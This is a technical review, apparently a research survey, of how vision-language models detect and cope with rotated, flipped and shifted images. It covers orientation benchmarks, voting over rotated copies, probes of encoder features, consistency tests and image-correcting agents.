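The paper suggests that training was moving between two local optima, meaning two solutions that are each better than anything close to them. There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the model can tell that an image is sideways but has no information about the direction. Let q be the probability it gives to "90", so that "270" gets 1 − q. Half the sideways training images have each answer, so the average training loss is

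−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which has a single minimum, at q = ½. But the test counts only the model's most probable answer. At q = 0.51 the model answers "90" every time and scores 1.00 and 0.00, while at q = 0.49 it scores 0.00 and 1.00. Tiny drifts around one optimum would then look like violent swings in accuracy. The probabilities behind the answers would show which account is right, but the paper reports only the answers.

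In either case, this was a small training run on a small model, and it adjusted only a small number of added weights, so it doesn't prove that training can't teach the difference. Several newer training methods use rotation questions as exercises because the rotation applied to each image supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything. *V-GIFT* (2026) uses the same four-way question. *SSL-R1* (2026) shows the model both the original and the rotated copy, which should make the direction easier to work out. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) runs the exercise while the model is in use, so that it adapts to each new input.

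### Voting over rotated copies

The method that worked best for GPT-4o requires no training. Niu and colleagues turn the image anticlockwise by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and ask the model about each copy separately. They then subtract the extra turn from each answer:

vote = (answer − extra turn) mod 360,

where "mod 360" means adding 360 if the result is negative. The most common vote wins.

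Two hypothetical models could both recognise upright and upside-down images perfectly, while one labels every sideways image "90" and the other always swaps 90 and 270. Given an image rotated 90 degrees, the first model would answer correctly and the second would answer "270".

| Extra turn | The copy is really at | "Always 90" model answers | Its vote | "Always swaps" model answers | Its vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
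| 0° | 90° | 90 | **90** | 270 | 270 |
| 90° | 180° | 180 | **90** | 180 | **90** |
| 180° | 270° | 90 | 270 | 90 | 270 |
| 270° | 0° | 0 | **90** | 0 | **90** |

The upright and upside-down copies supply two correct votes, so the right result wins outright unless the model is wrong about both sideways copies. The model that always answers "90" gets the right result by 3 votes to 1, even though it can't tell the two directions apart. The model that always swaps them ends in a 2–2 tie. A model that guessed at random between the two directions for each sideways copy would win outright three times in four and tie the rest of the time, so it would be right 87.5% of the time if ties were broken at random.

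The method suits GPT-4o, whose main fault is its preference for "90". GPT-4o's scores on the small set became 0.86, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.86 at the four angles. Its score at 270 degrees had previously been 0.21. The remaining differences between angles are probably noise, because the four copies are the same four pictures whatever the image's original angle. The method should therefore do equally well at every angle, apart from ties and random variation in the answers.

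With the vote, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 0.52 and 0.56 at every angle. That is a large gain for upside-down images, which it had almost never recognised before, but its score on upright images fell from 0.95 to 0.54, so it would give a wrong angle for almost half of them. Most images arrive upright, so an agent built on Qwen would do better without the vote.

The method takes four model calls per image and assumes that the possible angles are known in advance. Covering rotations in 10-degree steps would take 36 calls, and the model would still have to be good at judging small tilts. The method can't handle mirrored images.

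### Flips and other transformations

Guo and colleagues included flips in a shorter test. They applied one of their five rotations and flips to each of 200 images from various domains, then asked models to pick the transformation from a list. People got every image right, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly. The list had no option for an untouched image, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would "correct" an image that needed no correction. Each transformation was also applied to only about 40 images, which is too few to compare the five precisely.

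To build its training data, the team had GPT-5 write example solutions in which an agent repairs an image and then answers a question about it. Since GPT-5 could not reliably work out which tool an image needed, they told it the right one in advance and checked the repaired image against the original.

In *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) tested CLIP and SigLIP. Both models score how well an image matches a caption, and many vision-language models use one of them, or something similar, as their vision encoder. The researchers altered photos, for example by rotating, flipping or blurring them or changing their colours, and added a description of the change to each caption.

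In one experiment, models had to choose whether an original photo or an altered version better matched the extended caption. They chose the altered photo 41% to 47% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, they had to pick the right description of the change from 27 options. The best model was right 3.6% of the time, about the same as chance (3.7%).

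A third experiment seems to contradict these two, but it had no control with a false description. Given an altered photo, the CLIP models scored the caption that mentioned the change higher than the one that didn't in more than 98% of cases. A CLIP model that gives longer captions higher scores would pass this test too. Anis and colleagues also note that the two scores were nearly identical.

These averages are weak evidence about rotation and flips in particular. In the paper's breakdown of its data by type of change, colour, processing, distortion and clarity account for 100%, so either geometric changes were rare or the team counted them under one of those headings. An encoder that fails to match a picture with the words "rotated by 90 degrees" may also still represent the rotation. People rarely mention a photo's orientation in its caption, so CLIP had little chance to learn those words.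 *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) looks for the angle directly in the encoder's features, without relying on words.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published RotBench scores for a model released in 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are more than a year old, and current models may do much better.

The closest substitute is the eye-chart test from July 2026, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. The models did best on an E that faces right, as it does in print, and their mistakes were concentrated in one direction. The paper explains this as models defaulting to the orientation they saw most often in training when they can't make out the real one. This resembles GPT-4o's tendency to answer "90", though a small letter on a chart is a very different picture from a photo on its side.

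Two other benchmarks from 2026 involve rotation, but a model could do well on either and still fail to notice that a scan is sideways. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether models can tell from two views how far an object has turned about its vertical axis, like a vase on a turntable. *RoTA-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models on an interactive 3D alignment task.

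### Repairing a rotation without naming it

An agent that can rotate an image and check the result only has to tell whether the image is upright. This suits most of these models, which recognize upright images well and upside-down ones fairly well. Turning a sideways image the wrong way leaves it upside down, so they have a fairly good chance of detecting the mistake.

GPT-4o's scores on the large set show how much this could matter. It correctly identified only 19% of images rotated by 270 degrees. If all its wrong answers were "90" and an agent built on it acted on each answer, the wrong turns would leave those images upside down. GPT-4o recognises upside-down images 93% of the time, so the agent could then correct most of them with a half turn, restoring 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.93, or about 94%, of all the images. This is an upper limit, because some of the wrong answers must have been "0" or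 "180", and the model may misjudge the same image twice.

Mistaking a rotated image for an upright one is a serious error because the agent then stops correcting it. An agent could keep making quarter turns until the image looks upright, without judging which way it was rotated. It would first see one, two or three wrong views, depending on the starting rotation. If it had a 10% chance of accepting each wrong view, it would reach the upright image 90%, 81% or 73% of the time. RotBench's accuracy scores don't separate this error from confusion between 90 and 270 degrees, which wouldn't affect such an agent, so they are a poor guide to how well an agent would correct images. GPT-5 might do worse with this method than its fairly good sense of direction suggests, if it mistook many of the sideways images it misjudged for upright ones.

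There is little direct evidence on whether it helps an agent to try a correction and look at the result. Guo and colleagues show an agent recovering from a wrong flip, but only in one example, with a model they had trained for the purpose. The rotation grid comes close to a test because it shows the model every possible correction at once, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited much. However, the model still had to work out a number at the end, whereas an agent could just keep the copy that looks right. Seeing the turned picture does seem to matter, since many models in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* could read both views of a picture but could not predict one from the other.

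An agent can detect a flip by looking at the image again only if the image contains something that looks wrong when mirrored, such as lettering. Without it, a mirrored beach looks as natural as the original, so the agent can't tell which one it has. This often does no harm, because the questions most affected by a horizontal flip are about text or left and right.

Noticing that an image has been transformed may also be harder in ordinary use than in any of these tests. The RotBench prompt tells the model to identify whether the image is rotated. Someone who sends a sideways receipt might ask only for the total, so the agent has to decide to check the orientation without being prompted.

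## What happens inside the model when an image is rotated

An agent may fail to notice that a receipt is sideways because its vision encoder loses the orientation, or because its language model doesn't use the orientation information the encoder provides. The second fault should be easier to fix, since a better prompt or more training of the language model might be enough.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* cites two earlier groups of researchers who suspected that the encoder caused the problem, because encoders such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions rather than to measure angles. Most of the evidence since then suggests that the language model is the cause instead, although much of it has gaps.

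### Ignoring a rotation or recording it

Write f(x) for the features that an encoder computes from an image x, and Rx for the rotated image. The features are *invariant* if rotation leaves them unchanged:

f(Rx) = f(x).

They are *equivariant* if rotation changes them in a predictable way:

f(Rx) = M<sub>R</sub> f(x),

where M<sub>R</sub> depends on the rotation but not on the picture. Invariant features would let a model read a receipt at any angle, but it could never tell that the receipt was sideways. An agent that has to repair the image needs features that record the rotation.

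In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders keep this record. They trained a small classifier to tell, from an encoder's features, whether the second image in a pair showed the same thing rotated or a mirrored version. For strings of text, all the encoders in their main comparison held the necessary information in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 (an encoder trained without captions) still held it in the last layer. An encoder trained only to name objects did poorly, possibly because that training rewards ignoring an object's pose.

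*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar decline in late layers for the slant of textured surfaces, but the slant could still be recovered from the features that the language model received.

### Rotated characters

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared encoder features with the answers of complete models. They used printed letters in Times New Roman, handwritten English letters, and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. For each upright character and its rotated copy, they computed the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors a and b:

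cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Similarity was high for turns of up to 30 degrees and fell as the angle grew. It fell most steeply for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and stayed higher for SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For English letters the decline was fairly steady, while for some other scripts the similarity fell and rose again.

Qiu and colleagues take the high similarity as a sign that the encoder handles rotation. But images of two different black characters on white backgrounds may also have similar features, and the paper doesn't report the similarity for such pairs.

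High similarity also doesn't show whether the features encode the angle. Suppose an encoder represents a character as the vector (10, cos θ, sin θ), where θ is its rotation. The upright character gives (10, 1, 0) and a quarter turn gives (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, yet the last two numbers determine the angle exactly.

To test for the angle directly, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some property from another model's features. Qiu and colleagues gave their probe the features of both the upright and the rotated character, and had it choose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. On scripts that were not in its training data, it was right 93% of the time with DINOv2's features, 83% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and with CLIP's, and 78% with SigLIP's. Guessing would give 11%. DINOv2, whose similarity fell the most, gave the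 best results, as expected if its features record rotation instead of ignoring it.

Complete models did much worse on an easier question. Qiu and colleagues showed them two characters and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second image was either the first character turned by 10 to 90 degrees or a different character, also turned. Each cell below gives the percentage of rotated copies the model accepted (the true-positive rate), then the percentage of different characters it rejected (the true-negative rate).

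| Model | Times New Roman | Handwritten English | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 / 100 | 4 / 98 | 2 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5 / 100 | 27 / 98 | 14 / 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 2 / 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 14 / 100 |
| Molmo2-8B | 5 / 98 | 45 / 96 | 41 / 97 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100 / 16 | 94 / 31 | 88 / 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 / 95 | 39 / 97 | 70 / 81 |
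| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 / 100 | 37 / 100 | 55 / 99 |

Nine people who took a shorter version of the test got every pair right.

Most of the models rejected nearly every wrong character, but a model can do that by answering "No" to almost everything, as Qwen3-VL-8B did. InternVL3.5-8B and Idefics2, an older model built on SigLIP, leaned towards "Yes". Idefics2 accepted 97% of rotated Malayalam characters but rejected only 5% of different ones.

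The paper also reports results for six individual Omniglot scripts. GPT-5.2's acceptance of rotated characters ranged from 8% in Braille to 37% in Grantha, a South Indian script, and it rejected at least 87% of different characters in every script. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance ranged from 21% in Balinese to 52% in Anglo-Saxon runes, and it rejected at least 96% of different characters. GPT-5.2's acceptance rates are far below its Omniglot average of 70%, although the six scripts were meant to range from the easiest to the hardest. The percentages are consistent with one trial per character, so this test may have used fewer angles.

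Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiarity with the content. Results on photos and sketches support this, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepting 55% of rotated photos but only 15% of rotated sketches. Results on characters are less consistent, as GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted more rotated characters from Omniglot's mostly unfamiliar scripts than from Times New Roman.

### Changing only the question

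A separate experiment shows that much of the failure came from a tendency to answer "No". Qiu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B choose between the statement that both images show the same character, one of them rotated, and the statement that they show different characters. On Times New Roman, its true-positive rate rose from 6% to 81%, and it still rejected every pair of different letters. The encoder processed the same kind of images in both versions of the question, so it must have preserved enough information to match most of the letters.

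On the other two sets, the new wording also made the model accept many wrong characters. Its true-negative rate on Omniglot fell from 95% to 39%. The paper describes this as trading one kind of error for another, but overall accuracy still rose by about 10 to 15 points on both sets.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same whatever the wording, so a bias towards "No" doesn't explain its misses. GPT-5.2 improved greatly after seeing one matching and one non-matching pair as examples. On Anglo-Saxon runes, its true-positive rate rose from 28% to 86%, and it rejected every non-matching pair.

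None of these questions tests whether a model can detect how far a character has been turned, which an agent needs to do. The wrong answers were always different characters, so a model with perfectly invariant features could score 100% just by matching identities.

### Can the angle be read from the features?

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* reports the most precise probes. These were linear probes trained to predict the sine and cosine of the rotation angle from the features of pictures rotated in one-degree steps. Their average error was below 3 degrees for every set of pictures. But when the complete models were asked for the angle of a rotated dog photo, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" for 149 of 180 rotations and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142.

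The gap is striking, but the probes were tested on an easy task. Each set contained rotations of a single scene, and a fifth of them were held back for testing, so a probe tested at 37 degrees had probably been trained on the same picture at 36 or 38. Each probe also had at least 500,000 feature values but only 144 training images in these sets. It may have learned how one dog photo changes as it turns, which would not help with a different image, such as a receipt. Qiu and colleagues' probes are better evidence on this point because they worked on unfamiliar scripts, though they also had the upright copy for comparison.

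Neither study fully settles whether encoders distinguish 90 from 270 degrees, the two angles that models confuse in RotBench. Qiu and colleagues stopped at 90 degrees, and the dog photos covered only half a circle. LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 did receive pictures in which a round patch turned through a full circle against a fixed background, and the probes' average error was about 2 degrees or less. So CLIP's features can separate the two angles within a familiar scene. When the researchers turned the background as well, the probes' estimates became nearly random.

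Other studies find a similar gap between the information in a model's features and the accuracy of its answers. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), a probe recovered the angle of a line to within 2.4 degrees from the features that Qwen2.5-VL-32B's language model receives. When asked which dot the line pointed to, the model made errors six to eight times larger than a probe's.

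*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives more reason to suspect the encoder. In one of its two orientation tests on small models, probes had little success at any stage. In the other, which used bicycles, probes could detect the direction at short range from the encoder's features but not from the language model's. Object size seems to matter, so the encoder may well be at fault when objects are small or distant.

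An encoder could correctly record that a receipt is sideways and still garble the digits of the total. The drop in reading accuracy could therefore start in the encoder even if the failure to report the angle starts later.

### Predicting a view the model has not seen

In RotOutBench, the benchmark from *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, models have to predict how strings, as well as pictures, will look after a half turn. The strings use six characters, such as b, q, 6 and 9, that turn into one another. The half turn reverses the order of the characters and turns each one upside down, so "6b" becomes "q9".

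The nine open models in the test had at most about 16 billion parameters. Most of them could read both versions, but the best predicted only 6% of the turned strings. The researchers then gave six of the models the strings as typed text, with no image at all. These are four of the six, in percent correct:

| Model | Reads original image | Reads turned image | Predicts turned string from image | Reads typed string | Predicts turned string from text |
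|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 | 92.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 | 100 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 | 100 | 3.2 |

The models also fail on typed text, so the vision encoder can't be the main cause. Stating the rule in the prompt didn't help. When given "6b" and told that the image was still upright, four of the nine models answered "b6", reversing the order without turning the characters. The prompts asked for only the string, which left little room to work through the steps, so a model that reasons at length might do better.

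On pictures that show different things depending on how they are rotated, Qwen3.5-VL-9B correctly predicted what the rotated picture would show 25% of the time. When it could see the rotated picture, it was right 57% of the time. All nine models scored between 18% and 26% when they had to choose the rotated picture from four candidates, around the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen3.5-VL-9B as it predicted turned strings. At each layer, they compared its internal state with its state in three other tasks, using 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The closest match was a task in which the model read the turned image and the prompt mentioned the rotation. They then used the model's output layer to score both strings at every layer:

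margin = score of turned string − score of original string.

The margin became negative in the late layers, meaning the model favoured the string shown in the image. The turned string never kept a stable lead in more than half of the examples. The model also paid less attention to the image than when it was only reading.

The paper suggests that the model partly forms the turned view and then returns to the original view. The low margin is consistent with the wrong answers, but the distances are weak evidence that the model forms a turned view. The closest task shared both an image and the rotation wording with the prediction task, and either could explain why the distance was small. A fairer comparison would include a task that asks the model, in similar wording, to read the upright image.

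This weakness matters most for an agent that must choose its correction in advance, as in V-QPP-Bench.

### Finding the cause

Similarity scores and probes show what the features contain, but the language model may not use that information. The features can also change without changing the answer. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, which concerns objects turning on the spot, a probe judged rough angles better than the model's own output layer did from the same internal state. The information was there at the last step, but the model didn't fully use it. However, a probe is trained for one task, so even this comparison doesn't show what went wrong.

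To find a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. One common method is activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies the internal values at one point in the model from the first run into the second, and checks how much the output changes.

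An encoder attaches a position code to each image patch to mark its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the column numbers, as a horizontal flip would, but left every pixel unchanged. On 84% to 93% of left–right questions, three models then gave the same answer as for a truly flipped image. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of answers.

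Some of that effect is disruption. Only two answers were possible, and shifting the code by half the grid also changed most of the model's answers. However, random shuffles changed answers more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. The language model evidently uses directional information from the encoder for some questions, so a general inability to use it can't explain the failures on rotation.

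Qiu and colleagues froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained only its language model on 3,729 sketches with simple captions, such as one saying the image shows a sketch of a dog. No caption mentioned rotation. After training, the model's true-positive rate on rotated sketches rose from 13% to 82%, and the model still rejected every wrong image. The encoder had therefore preserved enough information for this task, though the model may simply have learned to name both objects and compare the names.

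*Rotated, but How Far?* comes closer to testing whether models can use the rotation itself. Its researchers trained a small decoder to estimate the rotation from the encoder's features, then gave the estimate to the unchanged model as text. Average scores over eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points in three models, so these models could make some use of the rotation when it was stated in words.

None of these interventions tests why a model fails to notice that a page is sideways or misreads its text. Replacing all the features of a sideways receipt with those of the upright one would fix the answer, but only because it amounts to showing the model the upright receipt. A more informative experiment would change only the part of the features that encodes the angle, then check whether the model's reported rotation changes from "90" to "270" and whether it reads the receipt's total more accurately.

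## Transformations as a test of whether answers are reliable

A user who can't inspect a model's features can still check how it read a receipt by rotating the photo and asking again. If the model reports a total of $41.80 for the upright photo and $47.80 for the sideways one, at least one answer is wrong, because rotating a receipt doesn't change its total. The check works without an answer key, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it misses any error the model makes both times.

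### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about upright images, then the same questions about rotated copies. Suppose also that rotating the images does not change any of the right answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 79 | 65 |
| Right upright, wrong rotated | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong upright, right rotated | 1 | 15 |
| Same wrong answer both times | 19 | 5 |
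| **Accuracy, upright and rotated** | **80% and 80%** | **80% and 80%** |
| **Answers changed** | **2** | **30** |

A paired accuracy test would find both models unaffected by rotation, because each model's new errors and new right answers cancel out. Consistency measures the difference between them:

consistency = questions with the same answer both times / all questions.

Model A's consistency is 98% and Model B's is 70%. When a model's answer changes after a transformation, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so its error rates on the original and transformed images must add up to at least 1 − consistency. Model B's average error rate must therefore be at least 15%, which can be calculated without an answer key. Its true error rate is 20%. Model A's true error rate is also 20%, but the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1% because Model A nearly always repeats its mistakes.

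When the two answers agreed, Model B was right in 65 of 70 cases (93%) and Model A in 79 of 98 (81%), so agreement is better evidence of a right answer from Model B.

A model that picks its words partly at random may also change its answer when given the same image twice. An experimenter has to measure how often this happens, or remove the randomness, before attributing changed answers to the transformation.

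### Small shifts and 30-degree turns

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, removed the randomness by calculating how probable a model found each possible answer and taking the most probable one. They altered each image in several ways:

- shifting it sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with whatever left one edge reappearing at the other
- adding or cropping a border of up to 16 pixels
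- shrinking it to 90% and enlarging it again, or shrinking it and filling the space around it
- rotating it by 30 degrees in either direction

The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets, SEEDBench (general questions about pictures) and MMMU (questions from many academic subjects). The table gives the percentage of altered images on which the model changed its answer.

| Model and benchmark | Shift | Pad or crop | Shrink and enlarge | Shrink and pad | Rotate |
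|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SEEDBench | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SEEDBench | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SEEDBench | 14.5 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMMU | 7.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMMU | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 15.9 |

Rotation caused the most changes in every row. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 6–8% for geometric changes, but that figure excludes rotation. Rotation also caused the most changes on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, where it mostly turned correct "yes" answers into "no". Wani and colleagues plot the POPE rates but don't give the numbers. The model also answered "no" to nearly every question when shown a blank image, so it may fall back on "no" when it can't make out the object.

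Qwen3-VL-2B's results resemble Model B's. Of its 6,986 answers on SEEDBench, rotation turned 390 from right to wrong and 262 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points, although the model changed about 12% of its answers. Of 27,944 answers under sideways shifts, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points, and 6.2% of answers changed.

The changed answers cluster on certain images. Wani and colleagues tried eight shifts per image. If each shift had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of images would have had at least one changed answer, but only 16.8% did. The paper's most prominent figure, that 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer, covers 24 altered copies of each image. Some of these copies have a misleading label such as "Answer is B" written on them, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of geometric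 changes alone.

A changed answer is a modest warning sign. Qwen3-VL-2B's original answer was right about 46% of the time when rotating the image changed the answer and 64% of the time when it didn't (calculated from the paper's counts and rates). Its overall accuracy was 62%, so getting the same answer twice gives a user hardly any extra confidence.

The counts of right and wrong answers for Gemma look unreliable. By these counts, the 4B model got 23% of the unaltered SEEDBench questions right, but the paper reports 47% elsewhere. The rates in the table don't depend on the counts, because detecting a changed answer doesn't require knowing the correct one.

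Larger models were often less consistent. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than the 4B model on SEEDBench but changed more answers under every transformation. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models draw sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. The smallest of the eight models they tested, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, had the lowest accuracy (33%) but changed its answer on the smallest share of images. This may partly be because a model that favours one option whatever the image shows will rarely change its answer.

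### Movement behind an unchanged answer

The paper's title refers to its claim that a model's internal state can change a lot while its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues measured the distance between the model's states for each altered image and its original, as a share of the typical distance between its states for two unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the average was 4% for shifts, 9% for rotation and 78% for misleading labels.

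For geometric changes, this is weak evidence of hidden instability, because the averages include images whose answers changed. The 12% of rotations that changed the answer could account for nearly all of rotation's 9% if each moved the state by about 72% of the distance between unrelated images. The measure also covers the words of a freely written answer, so the same answer worded differently would count as movement. The striking figure for labels doesn't hold for Gemma 3 4B, where labels moved the state by 18% and rotation by 20%.

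Some movement is even desirable, since an agent needs it to detect a rotation.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Like a paired accuracy test, a consistency test is misleading if the transformation changes the right answer. If an experimenter mirrors 100 photos and 10 of the questions are about left and right, a perfect model changes those 10 answers and gets a consistency of 90%, while a model that ignores the pictures gets 100%.

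SEEDBench includes questions about spatial relations, and a 30-degree turn can change which of two objects is higher. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a breakdown by question type to future work. They also applied blur, compression and noise, which can't move objects in the picture, to 100 images from another dataset. Blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and compression changed 7.4%. The model can therefore change its answer when the correct one stays the same, but this doesn't show how many of the changes under rotation were mistakes. The sideways shifts are better evidence, because moving a picture by 16 pixels or less rarely changes the correct answer. The POPE results are also better evidence, because POPE asks whether an object is in the picture, and rotation doesn't change that.

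A second approach is to screen the questions. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a "dynamic test" for models they had trained by rewarding answers a program could check. They rotated an image only if the question didn't depend on orientation, and inverted its colours only if the question wasn't about colour. When cropping, they tried to keep the part of the image that mattered. They also resized and padded images, added speckled noise and changed their visual style. They warn that these safeguards reduce but don't eliminate the risk of changing the right answer. For instance, cropping a medical scan might cut off the abnormality needed to answer the question.

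Tang and colleagues' results are weak evidence about rotation, because their test also rewords questions, adds distracting sentences and switches between multiple-choice and open questions, and the paper pools the results for all these changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 68.4% to 21.4% on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, which they attribute to turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. On document questions it fell from 66.8% to 46.1%, which they attribute to changes in page layout that altered the task.

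The test exposed a weakness that accuracy on the unaltered questions did not show. Standard reward training raised the same model's accuracy on radiology questions from 64.7% to 73.5%, but on the altered questions the trained model scored 61.4%, lower than the untrained model's 66.1%. Tang and colleagues' method, which also trains the model to respond consistently to reworded instructions, scored 65.3%. These accuracy figures don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

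### Edits that should change the answer

A model that answers "B" to every question is perfectly consistent, even when "B" is wrong. Tang and colleagues make this point in their mathematical appendix, where such a model fully satisfies their condition for consistency. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the image in a way that also changes the right answer.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, did this with 687 pairs of images, mostly computer-generated puzzles and diagrams. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit gives them different right answers. The edit might add an object to a group the model has to count, change a printed number or reorient a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam. Zhu and colleagues report two scores:

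- **Pair accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the model gets both images right.
- **Collapse rate** is the share of pairs on which the model repeats its answer, counting only pairs where it got at least one image right.

The model that always answers "B" gets a pair accuracy of 0% and a collapse rate of 100%. A low collapse rate isn't enough either, since a model that guesses at random among four options has a collapse rate of only 29%. On average, it gets at least one image right in 7 of every 16 pairs, and in 2 of those 7 it gives both images the same answer. It would do badly on a consistency test, repeating its answer only a quarter of the time. A model needs to do well on both tests to show that it uses the relevant part of the image and ignores the rest.

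Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated their answers more often than random guessing would, a failure that was rare in the best models of early 2026.

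Other teams had trained five models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use image tools, but these did little better, with pair accuracies of 7% to 11% and collapse rates of 43% to 53%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that tools don't automatically make answers depend on the evidence. But they instructed every model to put its answer on the first line and not to write out its reasoning, which may have kept these models from using their tools at all.

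Zhu and colleagues also tested consistency by comparing edits to relevant parts of the image with edits of the same size to irrelevant parts. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the relevant edits and 40% of the irrelevant ones, which means instability may explain many of its apparently correct updates.

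In another experiment, each model saw both images in one conversation and answered the first before seeing the second. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39% of cases, compared with a collapse rate of 7% when it saw the images separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, and GPT-4o improved. The 39% and 7% rates use different sets of pairs, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that if an agent has already stated a total from a sideways receipt, it may repeat that total after turning the receipt upright.

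### Do the images have to be realistic?

Hardly anyone sends a model a photo rotated by exactly 30 degrees or mirrored top to bottom, so whether failures on such images matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

A transformed photo doesn't have to be realistic to reveal an error in a pair of answers. If the correct total is the same for both photos and the model gives two different totals, at least one is wrong, however strange the second photo looks. Realism also doesn't matter for showing that a model can't read a page in every orientation, because one clear failure is enough.

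Qwen3-VL-2B changed 12% of its answers when every image was rotated by 30 degrees, but this figure doesn't measure how often users would get a wrong answer in an app where almost every photo arrives upright. To estimate that, an experimenter needs to know how often each transformation occurs in real use and how much harm it does.

Concluding that the *upright* answer is unreliable falls between the two. A model may read upright receipts perfectly and mirrored ones terribly, and then its changed answers show only that it can't read mirror writing. The inference is safer when the model could easily have been given the altered image originally. People don't frame photos to the nearest 16 pixels, so if a shift that small changes the total the model reports, its first answer depended partly on exactly where the person pointed the camera.

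## Perfect correction compared with the agent's own correction

When a model gives different totals for two copies of a receipt, the user has to decide which one to believe. An agent that turned every photo upright before reading it would remove this problem. To measure how close agents come to this, an experimenter can alter a picture, let the agent try to correct it, and compare the result with a perfect correction, which the experimenter can make by reversing the known alteration.

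Zhang and colleagues compare perfect correction with the agent's own correction in V-QPP-Bench, a benchmark they released in February 2026 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML later that year.

### How the benchmark works

The questions in V-QPP-Bench require facts that the picture doesn't contain. For example, a user might send a photo of a lake and ask which country it is in. A search program, called the retriever, turns the photo into a list of numbers and finds the five passages whose numbers are closest to the photo's. The model then answers from the photo, the question and those passages.

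In one of the paper's examples, the retriever finds a passage about Lake Sils and the model correctly answers "Switzerland". When the researchers flip the photo top to bottom, the retriever returns a passage about an American hydroelectric project, and the model replies that it can't answer. Flipping the photo back corrects both the retrieval and the answer.

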